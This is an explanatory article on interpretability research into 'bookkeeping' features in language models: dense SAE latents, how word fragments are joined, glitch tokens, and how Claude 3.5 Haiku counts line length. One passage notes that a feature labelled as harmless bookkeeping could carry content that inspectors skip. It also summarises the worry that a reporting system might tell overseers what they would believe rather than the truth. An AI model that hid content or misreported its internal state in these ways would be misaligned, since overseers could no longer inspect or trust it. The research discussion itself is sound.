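# Internal bookkeeping features in language models that have no counterpart in the world

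## What bookkeeping features are

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every possible next piece of text, how likely that piece is to follow. Between input and output the network produces long lists of numbers, and researchers have learned to find patterns in them that stand for something recognisable. The field calls these patterns features. Many stand for things a text can be about: Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. (The first version of their study dates from 2024.)

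Other features have no such subject. Some track the number of characters in the current line, some mark which fragments make up one word, and some adjust how confident the output is. A bookkeeping feature tracks the text as text, its encoding, or the model's own computation, rather than anything the text is about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, classes the part of speech of the current word and the length of a line as "low-level bookkeeping", and distinguishes them from entities such as the bridge, psychological states such as desperation, and the recognition that a conversation is a test.

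Work on such features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines as reverse engineering what neural networks have learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Bookkeeping features fit the last part of that definition less easily, because people have an everyday word for a bridge but not for the third fragment of a word that the input format split into three.

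### From text to prediction

Before a model processes the sentence "The harbourmaster waved the ferry into its berth," a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. Common words usually get one token each, and rarer words are split into pieces, so a tokenizer might turn "harbourmaster" into "har", "bour" and "master". Different tokenizers cut words differently. The model receives only an identifying number for each token, not its letters.

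Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose stacked layers process every token position in parallel. Each position has a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations*, this vector encodes little more than the current token's identity. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, the vector at "ferry" starts as roughly a code for "ferry" and is finally converted into scores, where "into" should rank high. The numbers at one position in one layer are called an activation.

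Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position, each head distributes a total weight of one over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. A head at "waved" might put most of its weight on "master" and so add information about who is waving. The weights must sum to one even when no position has information useful to the head, and much of the weight then goes to an attention sink, usually the first token.

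### Finding features and testing them

The obvious place to look for features is the single neuron, one of the small computing units inside a layer. It mostly disappoints. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They attribute such mixtures to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. On this view a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is approximately a sum:

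x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this input. The scheme can work because most strengths are zero on any given input. On the word "ferry", perhaps a few dozen features are active, for example one for boats and one for nouns, while the thousands for chemistry, tax law and Korean are zero.

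A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns such a decomposition from examples. Its encoder computes the strengths from the activation and sets every negative value to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training penalises the squared distance between this sum and the original activation, and discourages many nonzero strengths at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a model layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Each entry is called a latent, and it is an estimate of a feature, sometimes a poor one. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they read the recurrence of features across models as a sign of some independent existence.

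They also say that a good interpretation must describe the inputs that activate a feature, and that the feature's effects on later computation must fit that description. A Golden Gate Bridge feature easily meets both requirements. Even the first is hard to meet for bookkeeping features. The passages that activate a line-length feature, for example, share no subject matter, so a reader sees no pattern until they think to plot the activation against the column number.

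A probe tests for a quantity the researcher already has in mind, such as the number of characters so far in the line. If the example sentence begins a line, "waved" ends at character 23. The probe is a simple regression or classifier that learns to predict this count from the activation at each of thousands of tokens, including "waved". If it succeeds on new text, the activations contain the information. To determine whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene.

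Ablation removes a direction or a component from the computation. If deleting the supposed line-length direction leaves the model just as good at placing line breaks, either the interpretation was wrong or the model has another way to track line length. Steering adds a direction instead. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The blogger Sean Goedecke wrote that it used the bridge for every analogy and suggested it for every example. Steering a bookkeeping direction rarely has such an obvious effect, though it might put a line break in an odd place.

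### Three grades of bookkeeping

Bookkeeping features differ in what a person needs to check them. Some track facts about the document, so they do have a counterpart outside the model, the page itself, which is all a person needs. Anyone can count characters to confirm that "waved" ends at the 23rd character of its line, or look to see whether a quotation mark is still open, how deeply a bracket is nested, or how far a word is from the start of the paragraph.

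Checking a fact about the encoding requires the tokenizer's vocabulary as well as the text. For example, "harbourmaster" is a single word on the page, but one model's tokenizer might split it into "har", "bour" and "master", and another's might split it into two tokens or five. So "har", "bour" and "master" belong together only for a model whose tokenizer splits the word that way.

Other bookkeeping features represent facts about the model's computation, such as where an attention head puts unneeded attention weight, or how widely the model should spread probability across possible next tokens. Determining these facts requires the trained model as well as the text and the tokenizer, because another model with the same tokenizer could process the same sentence differently.

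So "no counterpart in the world" is barely true of line length, truer of word fragments, and almost completely true of spare attention. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Part of speech is a fact about the document only for someone who can read the language. Confidence is a property of the computation, but it depends on how predictable the text is, which depends partly on the text itself and sometimes on its subject.

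### Counters in recurrent networks

The early evidence concerns the document grade and predates transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) studied networks that read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward from each step to the next. They focused on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory consists of cells that each hold one number. Learned gates control whether a cell takes in something new, resets, or passes its value on to the rest of the network. The researchers trained such networks only to predict the next character, on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). Then they coloured stretches of text according to the value of a single cell.

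One cell in the networks started each line at a high value, which fell slowly with each character until the next newline. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if" in code, and one grew stronger the deeper the code was indented. The networks learned to track all of this without labels.

The quotation cell also held its state through a quotation of about 230 characters, although Karpathy and colleagues let the error signal travel back through only 100, so training could not directly reward a dependency that long. They suggest that such cells develop on short stretches and then generalise. Tracking distant text of this kind seems to improve prediction. The best recurrent network had a lower test error than a model that predicts from the preceding 20 characters (1.077 against 1.195 on the novel, 0.84 against 0.889 on the kernel code), and it did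 better on special characters that depend on text further back. However, the evidence for the individual cells is the coloured text, which shows a correlation but does not show that the gain came from these cells.

Later work tested the idea in a setting where the answer was known. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for inspecting recurrent networks, includes an LSTM trained on an artificial language of brackets and digits, where brackets nest up to four deep and every digit must match the current depth. The network's internal state changed mostly at the brackets, and several of its units corresponded to the stretches at depth four. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applied cell-by-cell inspection to a related type of network and found that definite or quantitative conclusions are hard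 to draw this way, and that the method becomes less useful as networks grow. The paper's "diagnostic classifiers" are an early form of probe.

### Dense latents

Bookkeeping features appeared again in transformers, where they were a nuisance. SAE training favours latents that are inactive on nearly every token, which suits a feature for something specific, such as a bridge. Some latents are still active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and reading the passages that activate them seldom reveals a theme. These dense latents could have been artifacts of training, and some researchers had started adding penalties to remove them.

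Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that this is a mistake. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its layers. The SAEs they examined had about 16,000 latents each. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

Their main test of whether dense latents are an accident of SAE training was a retraining experiment on layer 25, the model's last. They deleted the subspace that the dense latents span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE did learn dense ones. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries. If density were an accident of training,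 the new SAE should have learned dense latents in both cases, so the source has to be something in the residual stream. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens have such a partner. An SAE cannot assign a negative strength, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from a midpoint. It makes sense for bookkeeping to take this form, because every token has a position in its sentence, whereas something like a bridge is either present or absent. Sun and colleagues point out that position is always relevant to the next prediction. For example, the model has to predict where the sentence ends.

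They sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes, each with an automated test. The table's last column applies the three grades, which are not part of their scheme.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test for membership | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction | Document |
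| Context-binding | The topic currently in play, which varies from text to text | Of the continuations that steering changes, over 75% move to the expected topic | Unclear: the topic is worldly, the slot that holds it is not |
| Nullspace | Parts of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next token; some regulate confidence | Over 20% of the latent's encoder weight lies in the 10 directions the unembedding uses least | Computation |
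| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, share a first character | Encoding, on the output side |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts activity with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Document |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 | Unknown |

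Perhaps the strangest of these are the alphabet latents, which mostly affect tokens that start with a particular letter or pair of letters. One latent in the last layer is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 percent of the tokens it affects start with R. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents in that layer, 21 of them dense. Some were more specific, such as one for "br" and another for "sl". A text about harbours isn't about the letter R, but raising or lowering the scores of all the R tokens together may still help a model choose the next token from a vocabulary of fragments.

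The PCA class, by contrast, explains very little. It shows that a pair of latents reproduces the main axis of variation in the activations, but not what that axis is for.

The classification is less exact than it looks in a table. Sun and colleagues chose the cut-offs by judgement and used a fixed order of priority to assign latents that passed two tests. Because dense latents are active together so often, an SAE can reconstruct the activations equally well from blends of the model's real directions. A latent that blended sentence position with paragraph position would look like either one. They interpreted latents almost entirely in one small model, and the six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents.

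### How much of it there is, and whether it matters

That unexplained remainder is one reason to ask how many of a model's features are bookkeeping. Density alone isn't enough to tell, because a rare feature for one particular word fragment is bookkeeping too. *Verbalizable Representations* instead identifies the J-space, the part of an activation that corresponds to words the model is disposed to produce, and finds that most features lie outside it.

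It is also unclear whether bookkeeping features are harmless. Inspecting a model for dangerous reasoning involves labeling its features and looking for alarming labels. An inspector will skip a feature labeled "position in line", which is right if the label is correct and complete. But if a feature that tracks punctuation also carries content, skipping it is a mistake.

Both questions reflect an older worry about ontology mismatch, the possibility that a model may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond. The human owner thinks in terms of whether the diamond is in the vault, while the AI might represent only what occupies each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, since one can search the points for a diamond. But if researchers train a system to answer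 questions about the AI's internal state, and check its answers only where humans already know the truth, the system may learn to report what a human would believe, even when a thief has fooled the camera. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches that nobody would recognise as abstractions, and they suggest that language models may do some of their thinking in alien ways "that may not have short explanations". Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, was more hopeful. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post, reports that he expected concepts to grow crisper as models improve, up to about human level, and then to become "still crisp but now quite alien". Olah called the summary accurate and added, in a reply under the post, that he hoped people could still understand such abstractions, though with more and more effort.

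Most of the bookkeeping that researchers have explained so far supports Olah's version. A line counter is foreign to how people think about a text, but it can be explained in one sentence once somebody finds the right plot. Nobody yet knows whether the unexplained half of Gemma's dense latents can also be explained in one sentence each.

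## Joining word fragments

Word fragments are one case where researchers can say fairly exactly what the bookkeeping is for. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The merges take no account of meaning. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", with neither "north" nor "east" among them. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, and note that "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without one.

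A language model receives "patrolling" as the tokens "pat" and "rolling", and what it has learned about patting and rolling doesn't help it interpret the word. No rule derives a word's meaning from such fragments. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the model must store, in some form, which combinations of tokens stand for what. Researchers call the step from fragments to words detokenization.

### What the last fragment loses

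Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last fragment of a word is the first position where the model has access to the whole word. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the activation at that position encodes the earlier fragments, for example whether the activation at "Wars" encodes "Star". They trained linear probes to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens from a single activation. Each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B had separate probes, trained on 428,000 tokens from a public text collection. They tested the Llama 2 probes on 5,063 factual prompts that the model completes correctly and on 80,606 final fragments of words in Wikipedia articles.

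At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens falls sharply in the early layers, whereas on other tokens it declines gradually from layer to layer. For example, a few layers into the network, a probe often fails to identify the token "astern" from the activation at that token. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure.

Single-token names do not show this effect, and the probes recover the preceding token almost every time. The first and middle fragments of longer names also lose less than the last. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may survive in a form that the probe cannot detect. But the same probes work on other tokens, so the difference still needs an explanation.

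### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues then used the effect in reverse, to find out which token sequences a model treats as units. Let δ(t, i) be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

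The sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and i = −2. The sign s is +1 if the token i places away is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", so its score has seven terms. Four of them raise the score: the loss of "ary", "g" and "Cal" at the last position, and the loss of "Cal" at "g". The other three measure the loss of tokens before the word, which lowers the score. If "g" and "ary" were scored without "Cal", two of the terms that raise the score would lower it instead, so the score favours the complete word.

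An algorithm reads out a vocabulary by scoring every possible stretch of a document, then keeping stretches from the highest score down and skipping any that overlap one it has already kept. Sequences of several tokens that appear more than once go into the vocabulary. Five hundred Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 entries for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. "Berth", which is split into three tokens, ranks second for Llama 2. In a sample of more varied text, a row of 72 equals signs ranks fourth.

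These lists are poor inventories of the models' units. Of the Llama 2 entries from Wikipedia, 44.9 percent are multi-token words or names, and the list contains only about 1.6 percent of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama 3 the figures are 5 percent and 0.1 percent. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3, whose tokenizer has four times as many entries, groups longer expressions instead, such as "gold medalists". But its list also contains fragments such as "ate women's football", which look like errors. Nobody has a true list of a model's units to check against. The erasure effect still looks solid, at least in these two models.

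### How fragments become a word

If the fragments fade, something should replace them. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for this replacement in Llama 2 7B and three other models. They first compared 10,000 English words of two to four tokens with nonwords, made by shuffling the fragments of real words while keeping endings at the end. A classifier that labels an activation by its four nearest neighbours distinguished the two groups with 89 percent accuracy from the last fragment at layer 13. Its accuracy was only 61 percent from the second-to-last fragment, so the difference appears when the word is complete.

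They then asked which word the activation stands for. They split ordinary single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and found the entry in the model's input vocabulary closest to the activation at "ts". In 93.2 percent of cases, the closest entry was the original word in at least one layer. When they used typos instead of clean splits, the figure was 66 percent.

A word like "northeastern" has no vocabulary entry to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at the last fragment of such words and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model was told to repeat. If the model writes out the whole word, that one activation must have encoded it. Activations from layers 5 to 7 produced the right word 64 percent of the time, and for 77.4 percent of words, the activation from at least one layer worked. The model never reproduced the rest, perhaps because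 it has no unit for them.

Attention and the feed-forward networks together join the fragments of a word. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment attends heavily to the one before it, and in later layers this attention falls by up to 90 percent. The feed-forward networks, which transform each position separately, then add vectors that resemble the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted only those additions, which occur in about 5 percent of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of random additions changed almost nothing.

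Deleting the additions that match a word also makes the model worse at using that word. When asked for the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two, Llama 2 answered 88 percent correctly. Accuracy fell to 74 percent after random deletions, and to 41 percent when the additions that matched the country's name were deleted.

### Later tests of the account

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, reached some of the same conclusions without running a model. They used the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer to work out which earlier tokens each token would attend to most strongly. For "tarian", the top candidate in one head is "Liber".

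*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), the most detailed follow-up, confirms the two stages but disputes one description of the second. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. They paired split words that share a fragment, one that the model joins well and one that it joins badly. "Po" + "or" and "err" + "or" both end in "or", so only information from the first fragment can tell them apart at that position. Copying the attention output of Llama 2's second layer from "poor" into "error" moved the result 53 percent of the way to "poor". For pairs that share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1 percent of the way, while copying the feed-forward output moved it 53 percent. Attention therefore brings the earlier fragment to the position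 of the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second stage as retrieval from an inner lexicon, though a "soft" one that blends several vectors. Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, and the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. Looking up a stored entry should have produced a jump, so they argue that the network computes the word by a continuous transformation.

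The position of the split also matters. "Ad" + "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as the intact word, but after "advance" + "d", Llama 2 predicts "raft", as if "d" had begun a new word. All these experiments need an intact single-token version for comparison, so they cover only words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. They don't show whether words it normally splits, such as "northeastern", go through the same process.

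Models differ in how well they handle odd splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that cutting text at random places lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 3.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 11.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Some models evidently learn detokenization more thoroughly than others.

### Vocabulary entries that stand for almost nothing

All of this requires the model to have seen a token often enough to learn something about it, but some vocabulary entries hardly occur in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call such entries under-trained tokens and trace most of them to developers building the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different text. A single document in the tokenizer's data can be enough to create these tokens. StarCoder2, a model for code, has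 several long tokens of run-together Latin because of one document that demonstrated the longest possible variable names in Java.

Byte-pair encoding itself produces other rarely used tokens, because it keeps the intermediate results of its merges. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", which was merged further to form the username "TheNitromeFan". Wherever the full name occurs, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one almost never appears in the model's input.

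Lack of training leaves traces in a model's weights. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, so the input vector of a token that never appears drifts towards zero. For models that use a single matrix for input and output, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's entry resembles entries known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent of its tokens, and confirmed a token as undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent.

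Typically, 0.1 to 1 percent of the tokens in a vocabulary failed. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had 10 confirmed failures, while Qwen1.5 32B, which extends a large tokenizer from OpenAI, had 2,450.

When one of these tokens appears in the input, the model has nothing to build a word from. Land and Bartolo report that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced the token with something else and then could not distinguish the input from their own wrong answer, or started repeating themselves. One entry in GPT-4o's vocabulary seems to make the model end its text.

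The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested the whole vocabulary of ten open models, and between 12 and 19.5 percent of entries failed. Their definition of failure is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. An entry fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and models miscount the letters of ordinary words too.

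Tang and colleagues found that a model took "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts when the name was a single token. Without changing the model, they replaced each bad token with ordinary fragments that spell the same string, which repaired 85 percent of them on average. So the model handles these strings better as fragments it has to join than as single tokens. The fragments have to suit the model, though. In three of the models, undoing the tokenizer's last merge repaired only about 40 percent of the bad tokens, and Tang and colleagues had to choose the fragments for each token by trial.

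### What remains of the fragments

A line counter is useful to the model in itself, whereas fragment identity is useful mostly for building the representation of a whole word. Once the last position represents "northeastern", "astern" is of little further use there, and both the erasure and the drop in attention suggest that the model discards it. Detokenization is unusual among the cases here because its bookkeeping produces a concept that has a counterpart in the world.

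The model discards the earlier fragments only locally, since they still have their own positions, where probes read them more easily and the model can go back to them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two sets of attention heads that work in parallel when a model copies text. One set carries over single tokens for verbatim copying, while the other carries over whole words and names and matters for translation. Some facts about spelling also survive within the word's own representation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the SAE latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B also encodes that the word starts with S.

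Activations are harder to interpret because the token at a position can be a bad guide to what the activation there represents. By layer 9, the activation at "astern" in "northeastern" should represent a compass direction and have nothing to do with ships. Tools that translate activations into single tokens cannot return "northeastern", because it spans several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that derives an activation direction for each multi-token concept, then tests the label by replacing that direction and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted.

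## Tracking position in lines and passages

A model that has joined "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" into one word may still need the word's length, which is twelve letters. Lines in source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often stay below a fixed width, so a model that learns to predict such text has to predict where the lines break. That requires a count of characters, which the token numbers don't include. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, keeps this count and predicts line breaks. Researchers probably understand this line counter better than any other bookkeeping feature in the literature.

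### The line-breaking task

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones, so that no line was longer than a chosen width between 15 and 150 characters. One of their examples is the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address at a width of 40:

| Line | Characters | Left over | Next word, with its space |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four score … ago our" | 34 | 6 | "fathers", 8 |
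| "fathers brought … continent," | 40 | 0 | "a", 2 |
| "a new nation … and" | 39 | 1 | "dedicated", 10 |
| "dedicated to … that all" | 37 | 3 | "men", 4 |

The first line holds 34 characters, which leaves room for 6 more. The next word needs 8, so the line breaks. On the fourth line, the next word, "men", comes much closer to fitting and is only one character too long for the remaining space.

The text never states the width, but each break gives a clue. The first line shows that the width is at least 34 and less than 42, since "fathers" didn't fit. The second line raises the minimum to 40, so a perfect counter could then narrow the width to 40 or 41. These widths lead to different predictions only at the end of the fourth line. Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability by the third line, at every width in the experiment. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how close Haiku comes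 to using the clues perfectly.

Nothing in these prompts asks for a count. (When a prompt does tell a model to count silently, the count can become something the model is able to say.)

### Adding up token lengths

Each token's input vector encodes the token's length. In the first layer, a few attention heads turn these lengths into a running count, partly by estimating. For the first few tokens of a line, each head puts its attention weight on the preceding newline, then switches to spreading it over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points. One switches after about four tokens and then covers the previous four to eight.

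This pattern gives each head a rough measure of the number of tokens in the line so far. A head that still attends to the newline adds a small count, equal to the number of tokens before its switch times the average token length of about four characters. A head that no longer attends to the newline adds a larger count. Each head then raises its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. If every word in the first Gettysburg line is one token, seven tokens at four characters each make 28, and the corrections must add the other 6.

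Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, and 1 is perfect.) Eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

### The count as a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This fit is not enough to conclude that the model stores the count along one direction, with higher counts further out. Gurnee and colleagues began with linear probes and made little progress.

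The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions along which the 150 resulting vectors vary most. Six directions capture 95 percent of the variance. In this six-dimensional space, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The linear probe can still read the count from this curve, just as a person's height above the floor on a spiral staircase is enough to tell which step they are on.

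Ten features that follow the count cover the curve in overlapping stretches. The researchers found them in a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At a word that ended at character 42, for example, they saw one feature that covers roughly characters 35 to 55 and another that covers roughly 45 to 65. Two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths locate the count between them. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

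The count can be described accurately as ten features or as one curve, but the curve is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with many separate features a "complexity tax", which they could avoid here only because they knew which quantity to plot. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the ten are more than an accident of training. Some features did split further. Of three that covered roughly characters 20 to 45, one was active at all line widths, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active near the end of the line.

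### Why not one dimension, or 150

Storing a number along a single direction would use the fewest dimensions, but it has two drawbacks. First, the vectors for 41 and 42 need to be some minimum distance apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. If all 150 counts lie on one ray at that spacing, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Second, transformers rescale activations before most steps, which largely removes differences in length, and vectors on a ray differ only in length.

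The second drawback is that plain numbers are hard for an attention head to compare. A head compares two vectors by their dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the count i and the width k were both plain numbers along one direction, the head could only compute something proportional to i × k, which has no peak or threshold where the line is about to run out. At the end of the first Gettysburg line, with 6 characters left, the product is 34 × 40 = 1,360. For a line that has reached character 100 of 150, with 50 characters left, it is 15,000.

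At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own perpendicular direction. That would take up 150 dimensions of the residual stream, which also has to hold everything else. It would also make 41 no more similar to 42 than to 120, so a slightly wrong estimate would be as bad as a wildly wrong one. If the counts lie on a curve in a few dimensions instead, neighbouring counts are similar and distant ones are easy to tell apart, while all the vectors keep about the same length.

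The similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then turns positive again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They got the same pattern in a simulation without a language model. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. The rippled shape therefore probably comes from packing the curve into so little space, rather than from anything peculiar to Haiku.

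### Comparing the count with the width

The width is available at each newline, where features encode the length of the line that just ended. These lengths also lie on a curve. The researchers found attention heads that compare the two curves, and they call them boundary heads.

A circle gives a simplified version of how this works. Suppose the model represents count i as a point on a circle:

v(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi)

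where ω sets how far the point moves per character. The dot product of the count i and the width k is then

v(i) · v(k) = cos(ω(k − i))

which depends only on the difference between them, the number of characters left. A head's weights can also rotate one of the circles by ε characters before the comparison. The result becomes cos(ω(k − i − ε)), which is largest when exactly ε characters are left, whatever the width. That is impossible with numbers along a single direction, where a linear operation can only stretch or shift.

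Haiku's curve is less regular than a circle but still close to a combination of such waves, which explain at most 10 percent less of the variance than the best set of directions. When Gurnee and colleagues passed the two curves through the weights of a boundary head, the head aligned each count with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.

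One such head isn't precise enough. The first boundary head examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, so relying on it alone would often mean breaking a line too early or too late. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. Each head is most sensitive in a different range, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes every value that matters. At "our" in the Gettysburg example, the combined output should indicate about 6 characters left.

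### Whether the next word fits

Whether a line should break depends on both the number of characters left and the length of the next word, which the model hasn't written yet. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts in which the model must identify a chemical element to place the break correctly. The text is 50 characters wide, and the last line of each prompt ends in "also called" at character 42. If the atomic number in the prompt is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits. If the atomic number is 13, "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a newline.

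At about 90 percent of its depth, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. The sum of the two vectors can therefore be plotted as a point, with characters left on one axis and word length on the other. A straight boundary separates the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't. "Fathers" is at (6, 8), where the line breaks, while a three-letter word with its space would be at (6, 4), where it fits. The researchers derived this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word rather than from its counting.

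Features that measure the distance to the end of the line appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the next word. Some later features raise the probability of a newline only if the likely next word is too long to fit, and others lower it when the word barely fits.

Haiku also uses the space left when a line ends. If a line breaks with 6 characters to spare, the next word must have at least 6 letters, or it would have fitted. "Fathers" has seven, and "men" has three, the minimum for a word following the fourth line. The researchers found a family of features for the number of characters left over after a break, which help predict the next word. They note that someone skimming examples might dismiss these as "newline" features.

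The account doesn't explain how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it treats words that take several tokens. The model's predictions at the end of a line look quite different from those on the same text without line breaks, so it apparently doesn't take its ordinary predictions and move the probability of every word that won't fit to the newline.

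### Interfering with the count

The evidence so far doesn't show that the model uses the count it computes. Gurnee and colleagues ruled out an unused count by altering it. They first removed the count's subspace from an early layer, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. This also gives a safety inspector some reason to think the subspace does little besides counting. Such a test can mislead when unrelated features share the same directions. The researchers think such sharing is less likely here, because the count is active on almost every token and would constantly interfere with anything stored alongside it.

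The researchers then changed only the count. At the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count. They repeated this for a range of counts. Changing just the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar intervention on the number of characters left also worked.

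A third test changed only the text of the prompt. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. In such files it makes sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. The researchers compare the effect to an optical illusion.

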